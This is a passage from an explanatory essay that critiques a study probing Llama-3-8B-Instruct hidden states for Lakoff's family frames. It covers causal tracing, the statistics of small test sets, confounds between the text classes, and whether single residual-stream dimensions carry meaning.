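The nurturing parent prompt is the same except for the name, and the expected answer is "empathy and understanding". To express the result as a share of the lost probability, one can use a formula from Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*:

recovery = 100 × (P restored − P corrupted)/(P clean − P corrupted)

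For example, if "punishment" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.02 in the noisy run and 0.31 after the restoration, restoring that one hidden state recovers 50 percent of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an older model. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to "The Space Needle", then restored states to see which ones brought back "Seattle". The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the prompt's last token also raised the probability. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result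 to the end of the prompt.

Asghari and Nenno expected frames to behave in the same way, with the frame's name as the subject. They found the two sites that they expected: the answer returned when they restored the last token of the name in the early layers, or the last token of the prompt in the later layers. They chose layer 17 for the probe because it was one of the first layers in the late site where restoring the state clearly worked. (They number the layers from 0 to 31, so this is just past the middle.)

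### What the trace says about layer 17

The late site would have appeared whatever the prompt was about. A transformer computes its next word from the last token's vector at the top layer, so restoring that vector must restore the answer. Meng and colleagues call strong effects there unsurprising, and Park and Jo, who traced ordinary facts in the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct, say the late site is expected for the same reason. They also found both sites, so neither is specific to frames.

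The late site is informative because of how early it begins. Restoring the last token's vector at layer 17 brings back "punishment" if the vector already contains what the model needs. Restoring it at a much lower layer does not, because attention has not yet fetched the information and will later fetch only noise. The trace therefore suggests that the information needed for the next word has largely arrived by layer 17. But that information could be just the next word. Restoring a vector that encodes "say punishment" would have the same effect, even if the vector represented nothing else about a strict father family.

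The prompt doesn't require much knowledge of Lakoff either, since someone who had never heard of him could guess from the word "strict" that a strict father punishes misbehaviour. The trace may well have followed that word, which Asghari and Nenno removed from the stories. Because the stories don't name the frame, they contain no "last token of the frame's name" to restore. A story's last token usually ends a finished paragraph, where the model has to predict what comes after the story rather than the word "punishment". So the trace gives a reason to look at layer 17 when a prompt names the frame, but it doesn't show where the model gathers a frame from a story that only illustrates it.

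Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add two limits on any experiment of this kind. Restoring a state can show that it is sufficient to bring the answer back, but not that it is necessary. The result also concerns only the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Here the noise removes everything the name conveys, including that a parent is involved, so the trace can't separate strictness from fatherhood.

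The noise may distort the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The effect of the feed-forward blocks had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, which largely disappeared with replacement. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and Asghari and Nenno do not report how much they used.

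A better trace for this purpose would swap one frame's name for the other's, as long as both names have the same number of tokens, and measure whether the model then favours "punishment" or "empathy". This would keep everything the two families share the same. It would also need more than one prompt per frame. Asghari and Nenno conclude from their two prompts that information about the frame "persists throughout the generation process", but their trace measures only the first word of the answer.

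If the paper probed only layer 17, which a separate experiment had selected, then the choice of layer did not inflate the result, as picking the best of 32 scores could have. But without scores from other layers, nobody can tell whether layer 17 is better than layer 5.

### The probe and its scores

For the probe, Asghari and Nenno kept only texts that evoked the intended frame according to both the annotators and the models, and controls that evoked neither family frame. They then asked GPT-4 for about 20 more stories to bring each family class to roughly 39 texts, the same size as the control group. They recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 17 for each text and held out 20 percent of the texts for testing. They started the logistic regression with all 4,096 dimensions and used elimination to reduce it to five dimensions, then to one.

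The paper's methods section describes a single task with three classes: strict father, nurturing parent and control. The results instead come from two separate tasks, strict father against control and nurturing parent against control. This change matters because a classifier with three classes would have had to tell the two kinds of parent apart, while neither of the separate tasks includes both.

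Each task has about 78 texts, so 62 are for training and 16 for testing. Asghari and Nenno report F1 and not accuracy, but on so few texts the scores reveal roughly how many answers were right. If F1 is averaged over the two classes and half of the 16 test texts belong to each, 13 right answers give 0.81, 14 give 0.88 and 15 give 0.94. These are exactly the test scores in the paper. (The F1 of the frame class alone can't be 0.81 on eight frame texts and eight controls.)

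| Frame | Dimensions kept | F1, training | F1, test | Implied right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict father | 5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 15 |
| Strict father | 1 (dimension 133) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 13 |
| Nurturing parent | 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Nurturing parent | 1 (dimension 529) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 14 |

If this reading is right, a probe that always answers yes on balanced classes would get an averaged F1 of 0.33, rather than the 0.67 it would get with ordinary F1. Random guessing would get about 0.5. The reported scores would then be further above chance than they look.

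### How much sixteen texts can show

With 13 of 16 texts classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy is about 57 to 93 percent. It is 64 to 97 percent for 14 correct and 72 to 99 percent for 15. So dimension 133 might be nearly as accurate as the five-dimension probe or little better than chance. The strict father scores for one and five dimensions differ by two test texts, and the nurturing parent scores are the same. The paper reports only one split, and another choice of 16 texts could easily change each score by one or two answers.

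Still, if the test was clean, the results are unlikely to be luck. Tossing a coin for each text would get 13 or more right about 1 percent of the time, and 14 or more about 0.2 percent of the time. The single dimensions very probably carry some information that distinguishes these classes.

The training scores add little to this. Asghari and Nenno limited the number of dimensions to keep the probe from memorising the dataset. This stops it from memorising through thousands of weights, but a search through 4,096 dimensions can still find one that fits by chance. If the labels were random and every dimension were independent noise, the best dimension would classify about 70 percent of the 62 training texts correctly, or 43 of them. Dimension 133 has a training F1 of 0.78, which corresponds to about 48 correct texts. The five best noise dimensions together would reach around 84 percent. These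 figures are somewhat too high because real dimensions are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances to get lucky. They still show why the held-out score has to be the main evidence.

The held-out score is good evidence only if the elimination never used the held-out texts, and the paper does not say when they were set aside. If the elimination used all 78 texts, the best of 4,096 noise dimensions would get 13 or more of the 16 right about one time in six, so the score would be very weak evidence.

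In three of the four cases, the test score is higher than the training score. A clean procedure usually gives a higher training score, because elimination picks the dimensions that suit the training texts. But a single test text changes the score by 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. Asghari and Nenno have published their data and code in a repository called Frames24, and the order of two steps in that code would show whether the cause is a flaw in the procedure or chance.

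The selection of dimensions 133 and 529 is less well supported than the scores. Asghari and Nenno don't report how often the same dimensions would remain after elimination on other splits, and they don't mention standardising the dimensions first. They also don't report how well each of the other 4,095 dimensions classifies the texts. If hundreds of them also classify 13 of the 16 texts correctly, dimension 133 isn't special.

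### What else separates the classes

Even a perfect score on a large test set would not show that the probe detects the frame, because the strict father texts differ from the controls in several other ways.

The most obvious difference between the frame texts and the controls is vocabulary. Asghari and Nenno counted words and found "father" in every strict father text. "Discipline" occurs 22 times, "children" 15 times, and "figure" and "son" 10 times each. The most frequent words in the nurturing parent texts are "children", "parent", "child", "love" and "care". Removing "strict" and "nurturing" left these words in place. The controls cover topics such as nature, hostile groups and the spread of information, so most of them probably don't mention parents.

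A search for the word "father" would therefore be a strong baseline. Suppose that one control in five contains the word, which is a high estimate even allowing for the Bible passages. The search would then classify all 39 strict father texts and 31 of the 39 controls correctly, or 90 percent of the texts, which is better than dimension 133 did on the test set. Asghari and Nenno don't report such a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the probe found anything that a word search would have missed.

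The subject matter could explain the results even if no particular word does. A dimension that responds to families would separate texts about either kind of parent from the controls. The two tasks ended with different dimensions, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, since several dimensions could carry information about families and the choice among them could be due to chance. Applying dimension 133 to the nurturing parent texts would have been an easy check. If it flagged them too, it would be a poor candidate for the strict father frame.

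Authorship also differs between the classes. At most 16 of the original strict father texts were available, so about 23 of the 39 in the final class must be new stories by GPT-4. The nurturing parent class has about 19 such stories. In the control group, GPT-4 wrote at most 24 of the 120 candidates, one per source for each of eight frames. If Asghari and Nenno drew the controls at random from these candidates, only about 8 of the 39 are by GPT-4. A dimension that only recognised GPT-4's style would then classify roughly 70 percent of the texts correctly in the strict father task and 65 percent in the nurturing parent task. The probes scored higher than this, so authorship is unlikely to explain their whole score, but it could explain part of it.

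Genre probably helps in the same direction. About 40 percent of the accepted texts in the recognition experiment were original stories, and the rest were Bible passages or science fiction. If the additional GPT-4 texts were all original stories, such stories would make up about three quarters of the strict father class, compared with 40 percent of the controls. The last token may reveal the genre directly.

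Matched pairs, written by one model in one genre, would remove most of these differences. Even without matched pairs, testing one family frame directly against the other would have removed much of the difference in subject, though it would still have left "discipline" on one side and "love" on the other.

### Whether the elements reinforce each other

Asghari and Nenno acknowledge that, given the small sample, the model may be using shortcuts, such as detecting "authority" or "punishment" in the strict father texts and "care" in the nurturing parent texts. They reply that every token affects many dimensions, so finding one distinctive dimension suggests that the elements of the frame reinforce each other.

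The reasoning seems to be that "father", "discipline" and "punishment" each leave their own pattern across the 4,096 dimensions, so if one dimension stands out, the patterns must overlap there, and the model may be combining the elements into something larger. This could be true, but the elimination procedure always ends with one dimension, and that dimension will be distinctive whenever the classes differ in anything the hidden state records. If the texts differed only in the word "father", that word would shift many dimensions, some more than others, and the procedure would return one that separates the texts well, even with no other patterns to reinforce it.

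Overlap would also not be enough to show that the dimension represents the frame. Suppose that a father in a story raises some dimension by 1 unit and a punishment raises it by 1 unit. A story with both would raise it by 2 units, so the dimension would look distinctive for strict father texts, which usually contain both. But it would only be adding up two topics, and it would give the same value to a story in which a judge fines somebody's father, which has nothing to do with how to raise children.

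Reinforcement in a stronger sense would mean that the elements together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a father who punishes his child for the child's own good might have an effect of 3 units, while the father in court has an effect of only 2. Testing this requires stories with each element alone, with both elements in an unrelated combination, and with both combined as they are in the frame. All of the study's strict father texts contain a father, and none of the controls were written to contain one without the frame, so the data can't separate an effect of the combination from an effect of the word "father".

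## Whether single residual-stream dimensions carry meaning

Finding a frame in dimension 133 is informative only if single dimensions of the residual stream tend to carry meaning. The transformer architecture gives no reason to expect this, because it treats all directions in the residual stream alike. Training does make some axes special, but most of the evidence concerns a few dimensions with very large values, and the effect on ordinary ones seems to be small.

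### The rotation argument

A rotation turns all the vectors in a space together and leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. Suppose a researcher rotates the residual stream of a trained transformer, replacing each hidden state h with Rh, where R is the rotation matrix. Two changes to the weights compensate for this:

1. Some matrices write to the residual stream: the embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Multiply each of them by R, so that W becomes RW. Every vector they add is now rotated, so the sum is rotated too.
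2. Other matrices read from the residual stream: the input matrices of the blocks, and the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for the next word. Multiply each of them by the inverse of R, so that V becomes VR⁻¹. The result is VR⁻¹Rh = Vh, the same numbers as before.

In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4), a neuron with input weights (1, 0) receives 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns h into (−0.71, 4.95) and the weights into (0.71, 0.71). The neuron still receives −0.5 + 3.5 = 3, but its input now depends equally on both dimensions instead of only the first.

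The argument also has to survive the rescaling step in front of each block. Llama uses RMS normalisation:

norm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ × hᵢ/RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h₄₀₉₆²)/4,096)

RMS(h) is the length of the vector divided by 64, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. The learned gains gᵢ do depend on the axes, because they stretch each dimension by its own factor. But a reading matrix always comes right after the normalisation, so the researcher can multiply column i of that matrix by gᵢ and set every gain to 1. The model still computes the same function, and the normalisation no longer depends on the axes, so the argument is exact. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the argument doesn't hold there without modification.

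In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation has only one gain and multiplied every matrix by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

A rotated copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would therefore give the same answers to every question about fathers as the original, but its dimension 133 would be a mixture of all 4,096 original dimensions. If training produced a random orientation, each feature would contribute about 1/64 of its size to a typical dimension. In the earlier example of a 3-unit shift, the best of 4,096 randomly oriented dimensions would classify only about 54 percent of the texts correctly. Real classes can be much further apart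 because they differ in many ways at once, so a good score from one dimension doesn't rule out a random orientation.

### Why neurons are different

The argument fails for neurons because a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's input separately. For example, a common function in older models replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the neurons changes the model.

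Researchers call a basis privileged if its axes are more likely than random directions to carry meaning. Neurons form a privileged basis by construction, so Gurnee and colleagues, who probed neurons after the nonlinearity, had reason to expect some features to sit in single neurons. That reason doesn't apply to the residual-stream dimensions that Asghari and Nenno probed.

### What training does to the axes

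Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's finding that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. The rotation argument can't explain this, because a random orientation would have spread such a large feature over all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found similar outliers in their own model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

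Elhage and colleagues measured this using kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. For one hidden state, kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. One coordinate that is 20 times the typical size, among 1,280, raises it to about 74. They found values far above 3 in the trained model, and almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the same hidden states.

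They then looked for a cause. Layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, but a model trained with a version that doesn't had, if anything, more extreme values. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained a model that stores its residual stream in randomly rotated coordinates and rotates it back for each block. It learned as well as the ordinary model. The kurtosis was about 3 in the stored coordinates but high in the coordinates the blocks used. When every block had its own random rotation, the effect nearly disappeared, so it seems to need many layers that share the same axes. All of these models performed about equally well, so a transformer doesn't need special axes.

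The remaining candidate was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same path whichever axes it uses. The path of Adam, which most language models are trained with, does depend on the axes, because Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. With a steady gradient of (3, 4), Adam moves about equally on both axes, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues concluded only provisionally that Adam was the cause, because they had reached it by ruling out other explanations.

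*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested Adam directly by training small GPT-2 models with different optimisers. One optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient into a random fixed basis, does Adam's calculation there, and rotates the step back. This detaches Adam's method from the model's axes. The models in the first five rows of the table have a single gain in the normalisation and a modified attention formula that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

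| Training | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp, a relative of Adam | 27.4 | 71 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Plain gradient descent, 8 times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per dimension | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary attention formula | 27.3 | 323 |

The first five rows support the suspicion about Adam. In the last two, extreme values came back under OrthoAdam when the model had either one gain per dimension or the ordinary attention formula, so Adam isn't the only possible cause. Llama has both. In a small model built like Llama 2, Kaul and colleagues found that kurtosis for all tokens after the first was about 170 with OrthoAdam alone and fell to 7 only when they also changed the attention formula. Adam probably contributes to Llama's special axes, but these experiments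 don't show that replacing Adam would be enough to remove them.

Kurtosis is also a poor guide to ordinary dimensions. In the example above, one coordinate out of 1,280 accounts for the whole rise from 3 to 74, and the other 1,279 could still be randomly oriented. Dimensions 133 and 529 might be among the few extreme ones or the thousands of others, and the evidence is quite different in the two cases.

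### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension has unusually large values on most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 passages through eight models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median absolute value was among the top 1 percent of all values in the layer, and found 12 among the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's last layer.

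Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations, which are even larger but occur at only a few tokens, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which contain massive activations.

Macocco and colleagues also studied what the last-layer outliers do. Setting the 12 outliers in Llama-3-8B to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 49.2 to 41.8 percent, whereas removing 12 random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the model also predicted 12,030 different tokens instead of 8,034. When they kept only the outliers, the model mostly predicted "in", "and", commas and opening brackets. They conclude that the outliers push the model towards frequent tokens, and that the other dimensions can outweigh this push when a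 rarer word fits better. Ferrando and colleagues review evidence that the size of outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token occurs in training.

Kaul and colleagues instead suspect that outliers are an artefact of the optimiser and don't represent a meaningful feature, since models without them perform equally well. Both findings can be true, because a model that develops outliers during training can come to depend on them, while another model does the same work in a different way. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) adds some evidence that massive activations, a related phenomenon, serve a function. When two small models had a separate, protected channel for their answers, massive activations formed again there.

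No published source seems to settle whether dimension 133 or 529 is an outlier in Llama-3-8B. Even the indices of the 12 last-layer outliers wouldn't be enough, because Asghari and Nenno probed layer 17, and Macocco and colleagues found that most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked at weights instead of activations and found 164 dimensions of Llama-3-8B to which the attention matrices give unusually large weights in at least three layers. Neither 133 nor 529 is in their short table of the most prominent ones, which includes dimension 4055, a dimension that stands out in the attention output of 30 of the 32 layers. The 164 make up 4 percent of all dimensions, so a dimension picked at random would probably not be among them.

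However, the elimination procedure may not pick at random. When a logistic regression has many more dimensions than texts and uses the usual penalty on squared weights, it gives each dimension a weight proportional to a weighted difference between the classes on that dimension. Dimensions with a larger scale therefore tend to get larger weights and survive longer. This is the opposite of the earlier three-dimension example, which had no penalty and unlimited data. Asghari and Nenno don't mention standardising the dimensions, so their procedure may have favoured large ones. Anyone with access to the model could check this by comparing the typical size of dimensions 133 and 529 at layer 17 with that of the others.

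An outlier dimension could still predict the frame. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in four small models trained further on a particular task, a threshold on a single outlier dimension could do the task almost as well as the whole model. But Llama was not trained to classify frames, and an outlier that mainly reflects how common the next token is could separate the classes without representing the frame. This could happen if strict father stories end in a way that makes a common token more likely to follow.

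Removing a single large dimension doesn't always do much damage. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that no one dimension dominates in Llama-3.1-8B, and that removing the largest, dimension 291, lowers accuracy by about four points. Removing the largest dimension from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, makes it produce only repetitive loops.

### Whether ordinary dimensions match anything

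If dimensions 133 and 529 are not outliers, the question is whether ordinary axes carry more meaning than random directions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba (which is not a transformer). Llama-3-8B was not among them.

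They reasoned that if the axes are arbitrary, rotating them shouldn't make them match anything less well. The procedure for comparing two models is as follows:

1. Run 627 sentences through both models and average each sentence's hidden states over its tokens, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation, which have extreme values.
2. For each dimension of one model, use part of the sentences to find the single dimension of the other model that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively.
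3. Keep these pairs fixed, measure their correlations on held-out sentences, and take the average.
4. Rotate the axes of the second model a little, repeat steps 2 and 3, and continue until the rotation is completely random.

The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 on their native axes (the ones that training produced) and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The average difference was 0.021, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and the correlation was higher on the native axes for all 12 pairs. The pair made up of two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds had a higher native correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

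A search over hundreds of dimensions finds one that correlates at about 0.25 even when the axes are random mixtures, so most of the match does not depend on the native axes. Using the native axes adds less than a tenth to that correlation, but the increase is so consistent that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of target. One was the brain activity of people reading the same sentences, with each small region of the brain's language network matched to one dimension. The other was a set of linguistic features:

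| Target | Native score minus score after random rotation | Models with a higher native score |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
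| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The differences in the brain results look tiny partly because the scans are noisy. The correlations were only 0.065 and 0.071 in the native basis, and a random rotation lowered them by 17 and 27 percent.

Of these targets, the emotional ratings are the closest to the family frames, because they cover how pleasant and exciting people find a word and how much in control it makes them feel. The results for these ratings are also among the weaker ones. Halfway through the network, around layer 17 in Llama, only 7 of the 12 models had a higher native score on them, which could easily be chance.

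These differences would be hard to detect with a frame probe. Suppose that a single dimension classifies 81 percent of the texts correctly, as dimension 133 seems to, that its values follow a bell curve within each class, and that the classes are equal in size. Its correlation with the label is then about 0.66. A random rotation lowers the correlation for most of these features by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, which here would lower the accuracy by two or three points, or less than one of the 16 texts in Asghari and Nenno's test set. So if the frames behave like these features, a researcher could get almost the same score from a model whose axes had no meaning.

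de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best possible match, and tested it on held-out data. It beat the native axes for every model and every target. For the brain data, using all the regions that respond to language, the native axes achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random ones. The correlations with the linguistic features rose to between 0.59 and 0.78, which the paper describes as far above the native scores. One shared rotation worked about as well for all 16 feature tasks as a separate rotation for each. A single coordinate system can therefore have an axis close to each of these features, but it isn't the one the models come with. This suggests that a frame's best direction is probably a mixture of dimensions too.

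One of the study's results is more favourable to sparse probes. In every model, the weights of dense linear probes for the same features were more concentrated on a few dimensions in the native axes than after a random rotation. A five-dimension probe could therefore gain more from the native axes than the average correlations suggest. But the weights could still be spread over many dimensions, and the study didn't test how accurate a probe using only a few of them would be.

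Training seems to create most of the effect. In Pythia models of five sizes, the average difference between native and rotated axes was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer may be responsible. They also propose that a dimension may respond to the same things as a few neurons if it receives most of its input from them. They haven't tested this yet, but it would plausibly explain how a frame comes to align with an axis.

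### Two models from different seeds

A second study points towards more arbitrary axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters from different random seeds. Because two models can use different coordinates for the same thing, he first aligned a pair of them by their output matrices, which assign a direction to each possible next word. The aligned outputs agreed fairly well (R² = 0.81). He then compared the directions in which the two models hold concepts in their intermediate layers. (Oskin calls a set of such directions a "frame", which has nothing to do with Lakoff's frames.)

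The directions in the two models were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. The same measurement within one model gave about 20 degrees. So although the two models gave similar results for words, their concept directions were apparently unrelated. The paper describes only briefly how it computes the angle, and the comparison involves one pair of small models, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

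Oskin gives further evidence that the orientation is arbitrary. He drew a coordinate system at random before training and added a penalty that pushed the first half of the network to use it. Seven of eight models trained successfully and adopted it, with little loss of quality. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that transformers can learn equally well in rotated coordinates.

The two studies are compatible. de Varda and colleagues search for each dimension's best partner, wherever it is, and test whether native axes have slightly better partners than rotated ones. Oskin fixes the alignment in advance and tests whether the concepts as a whole point in the same direction. A small advantage for native axes would barely change his average. The gap between 89.7 and 91.4 degrees is a difference in cosine of only 0.03, and a weak effect could easily go unnoticed in a number that small.

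The directions also change between layers of a single model. Oskin found that the arrangement of concepts rotates by about 29 degrees per layer, nearly as a rigid whole. Llama-3-8B has more layers, so the arrangement may rotate less at each one, but a dimension that separates the classes at layer 17 may not be the best one at layer 20.

### Finding dimension 133 again

If Meta trained Llama-3-8B again from another random seed, there would be no reason to look for the frame in dimension 133. Swapping dimensions 133 and 2,000 throughout the weights, gains included, gives a model that computes the same thing. Unlike a general rotation, a swap also doesn't change how Adam trains the model, because Adam updates each weight separately. So if training gives a frame its own dimension, the starting weights determine which one, and each of the 4,096 is equally likely. The sign is arbitrary too, so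 a high value might indicate the frame in one model and a low value in the other.

A fairer test would look for a dimension that responds to the same texts, whatever its number. The results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that it would find a weak match. The average correlation between matched dimensions in the two copies of Pythia-160M was 0.30, so they share only about 9 percent of their variation. Some dimensions must match better than average, and the frame dimension might be one of them, but nobody has checked. Oskin's result suggests that aligning the two models by their vocabularies wouldn't help find the match.

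Repeating the elimination on the new model would always produce some dimension, but that dimension would count as a counterpart of 133 only if the two also rose and fell together on texts that neither probe had used.

Dimension 133 is more likely to keep its meaning across models that share the same original training. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* reports that outlier dimensions remain outliers after further training, whatever the task or random seed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a further-trained version of Llama-3-8B, so if dimension 133 tracks something in one, it may well track something similar in the other. Researchers could check this with Asghari and Nenno's published texts without training a new model.

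## Tests that tell a localised feature from a distributed one

A good score for dimension 133 could mean that the strict father frame is in that dimension, that the frame is spread over hundreds of dimensions, or that the probe detected something other than the frame. Several tests help distinguish these possibilities, and most need only recorded hidden states and more texts. Each test misses different things, and what it misses is easiest to see in cases where the right answer is known.

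### Cases that can be calculated

Suppose that two classes of text lie 4 units apart and that every dimension has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best probe's accuracy is the share of a standard bell curve below D/2, where D is the distance between the classes in the dimensions that the probe uses. If one dimension carries the whole difference, a probe that uses only that dimension has D = 4 and classifies 97.7 percent of the texts correctly, and adding more dimensions doesn't improve its accuracy.

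If 100 dimensions share the difference equally, each moves by 4/√100 = 0.4 units, and a probe on k of them has D = 0.4√k. Its accuracy is about 58 percent for k = 1, 67 percent for k = 5, 84 percent for k = 25 and 98 percent for k = 100. A dense probe gets the same score whether the feature is localised or distributed, so its score alone can't be used to distinguish them.

Two other cases are harder to recognise. One dimension may carry half of the squared distance while 100 others share the rest, or ten dimensions may be exact copies of each other, noise included. The table gives the accuracy in percent for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions and unlimited training texts:

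| Where the difference lies | Best dimension | Best five | All | All but the best | Best dimension after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 98 | 98 | 98 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 dimensions equally | 58 | 67 | 98 | 98 | 55 |
| Half in one, half in 100 others | 92 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 55 |
| Ten copies of one dimension | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 64 |

In the third row, a researcher who stopped at five dimensions would probably call the feature localised, even though a probe could detect it just as well from the other dimensions without the best one.

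### Why real activations are harder

Dimensions in real models vary together, which can make a distributed feature look sparse. Suppose the 100 dimensions in the second row also share some noise, so that any two have a correlation of 0.2. The accuracy is then 58 percent for k = 1, 63 percent for k = 5, 66 percent for k = 25 and 67 percent for k = 100. The curve levels off early because averaging can't remove noise that all the dimensions share, even though the feature is still spread evenly across all 100.

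Correlated noise can also make a localised feature look distributed. If dimension A separates the classes by 1 unit, a probe on A alone gets 69 percent accuracy. Dimension B may carry no information about the classes but have a correlation of 0.9 with A's noise. A probe can then subtract most of that noise by giving B a negative weight, which raises the accuracy to 87 percent even though the feature is only in A.

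A bigger problem is that two sets of texts usually differ in many ways at once. A one-dimension probe could separate strict father stories from the controls by using a dimension that responds to the word "father", and miss the frame, which might be spread over 100 other dimensions.

Small samples also make a dense probe's training score uninformative. Asghari and Nenno had about 62 training texts per task and 4,096 numbers for each text. To give +1 for some texts and −1 for the others, the probe must satisfy about 62 equations with 4,096 unknown weights, which is almost always possible, whatever the labels. A curve of accuracy against k should therefore use only scores on held-out texts.

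Even a dense probe's held-out score can mislead when the dataset is small, because small errors in thousands of weights add up. In the first two rows of the table, a dense probe that weights each dimension by its mean difference in 62 training texts would get only about 68 percent on new texts, while a one-dimension probe would still get 98 percent in the first row. So on a small dataset, a sparse probe that beats a dense one is evidence of a concentrated difference, but a weak dense probe doesn't show that the other dimensions are uninformative.

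### The score as k grows

The most common test is to plot the held-out score against k, the number of dimensions the probe can use, and compare it with a dense probe's score. If one dimension scores as well as any larger number, the feature is not spread evenly across dimensions with independent noise. Other dimensions may still carry copies of it, and the probe may have found something that accompanies the frame rather than the frame itself.

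Probes for grammar often stop improving after a few dimensions. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call information "focal" if a few dimensions carry it and "dispersed" if it is spread out. Across 36 languages, they could read most grammatical attributes reliably from a few dimensions of BERT. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that some combinations of language and attribute need more dimensions than others, so even a single attribute, such as grammatical number, can be more spread out in one language than in another.

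Gurnee and colleagues ran the largest early study of this kind on neurons, covering seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented features more sparsely. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser with size, but those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.

They suggest two explanations. Larger models learn rarer features and may give some of them their own neurons. But a larger model can split a broad feature into narrower ones. Instead of one neuron for words in capitals, for example, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model. A frame that one dimension picks out in an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore need several in a larger model, and one that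 needs several in the smaller model could need only one in the larger.

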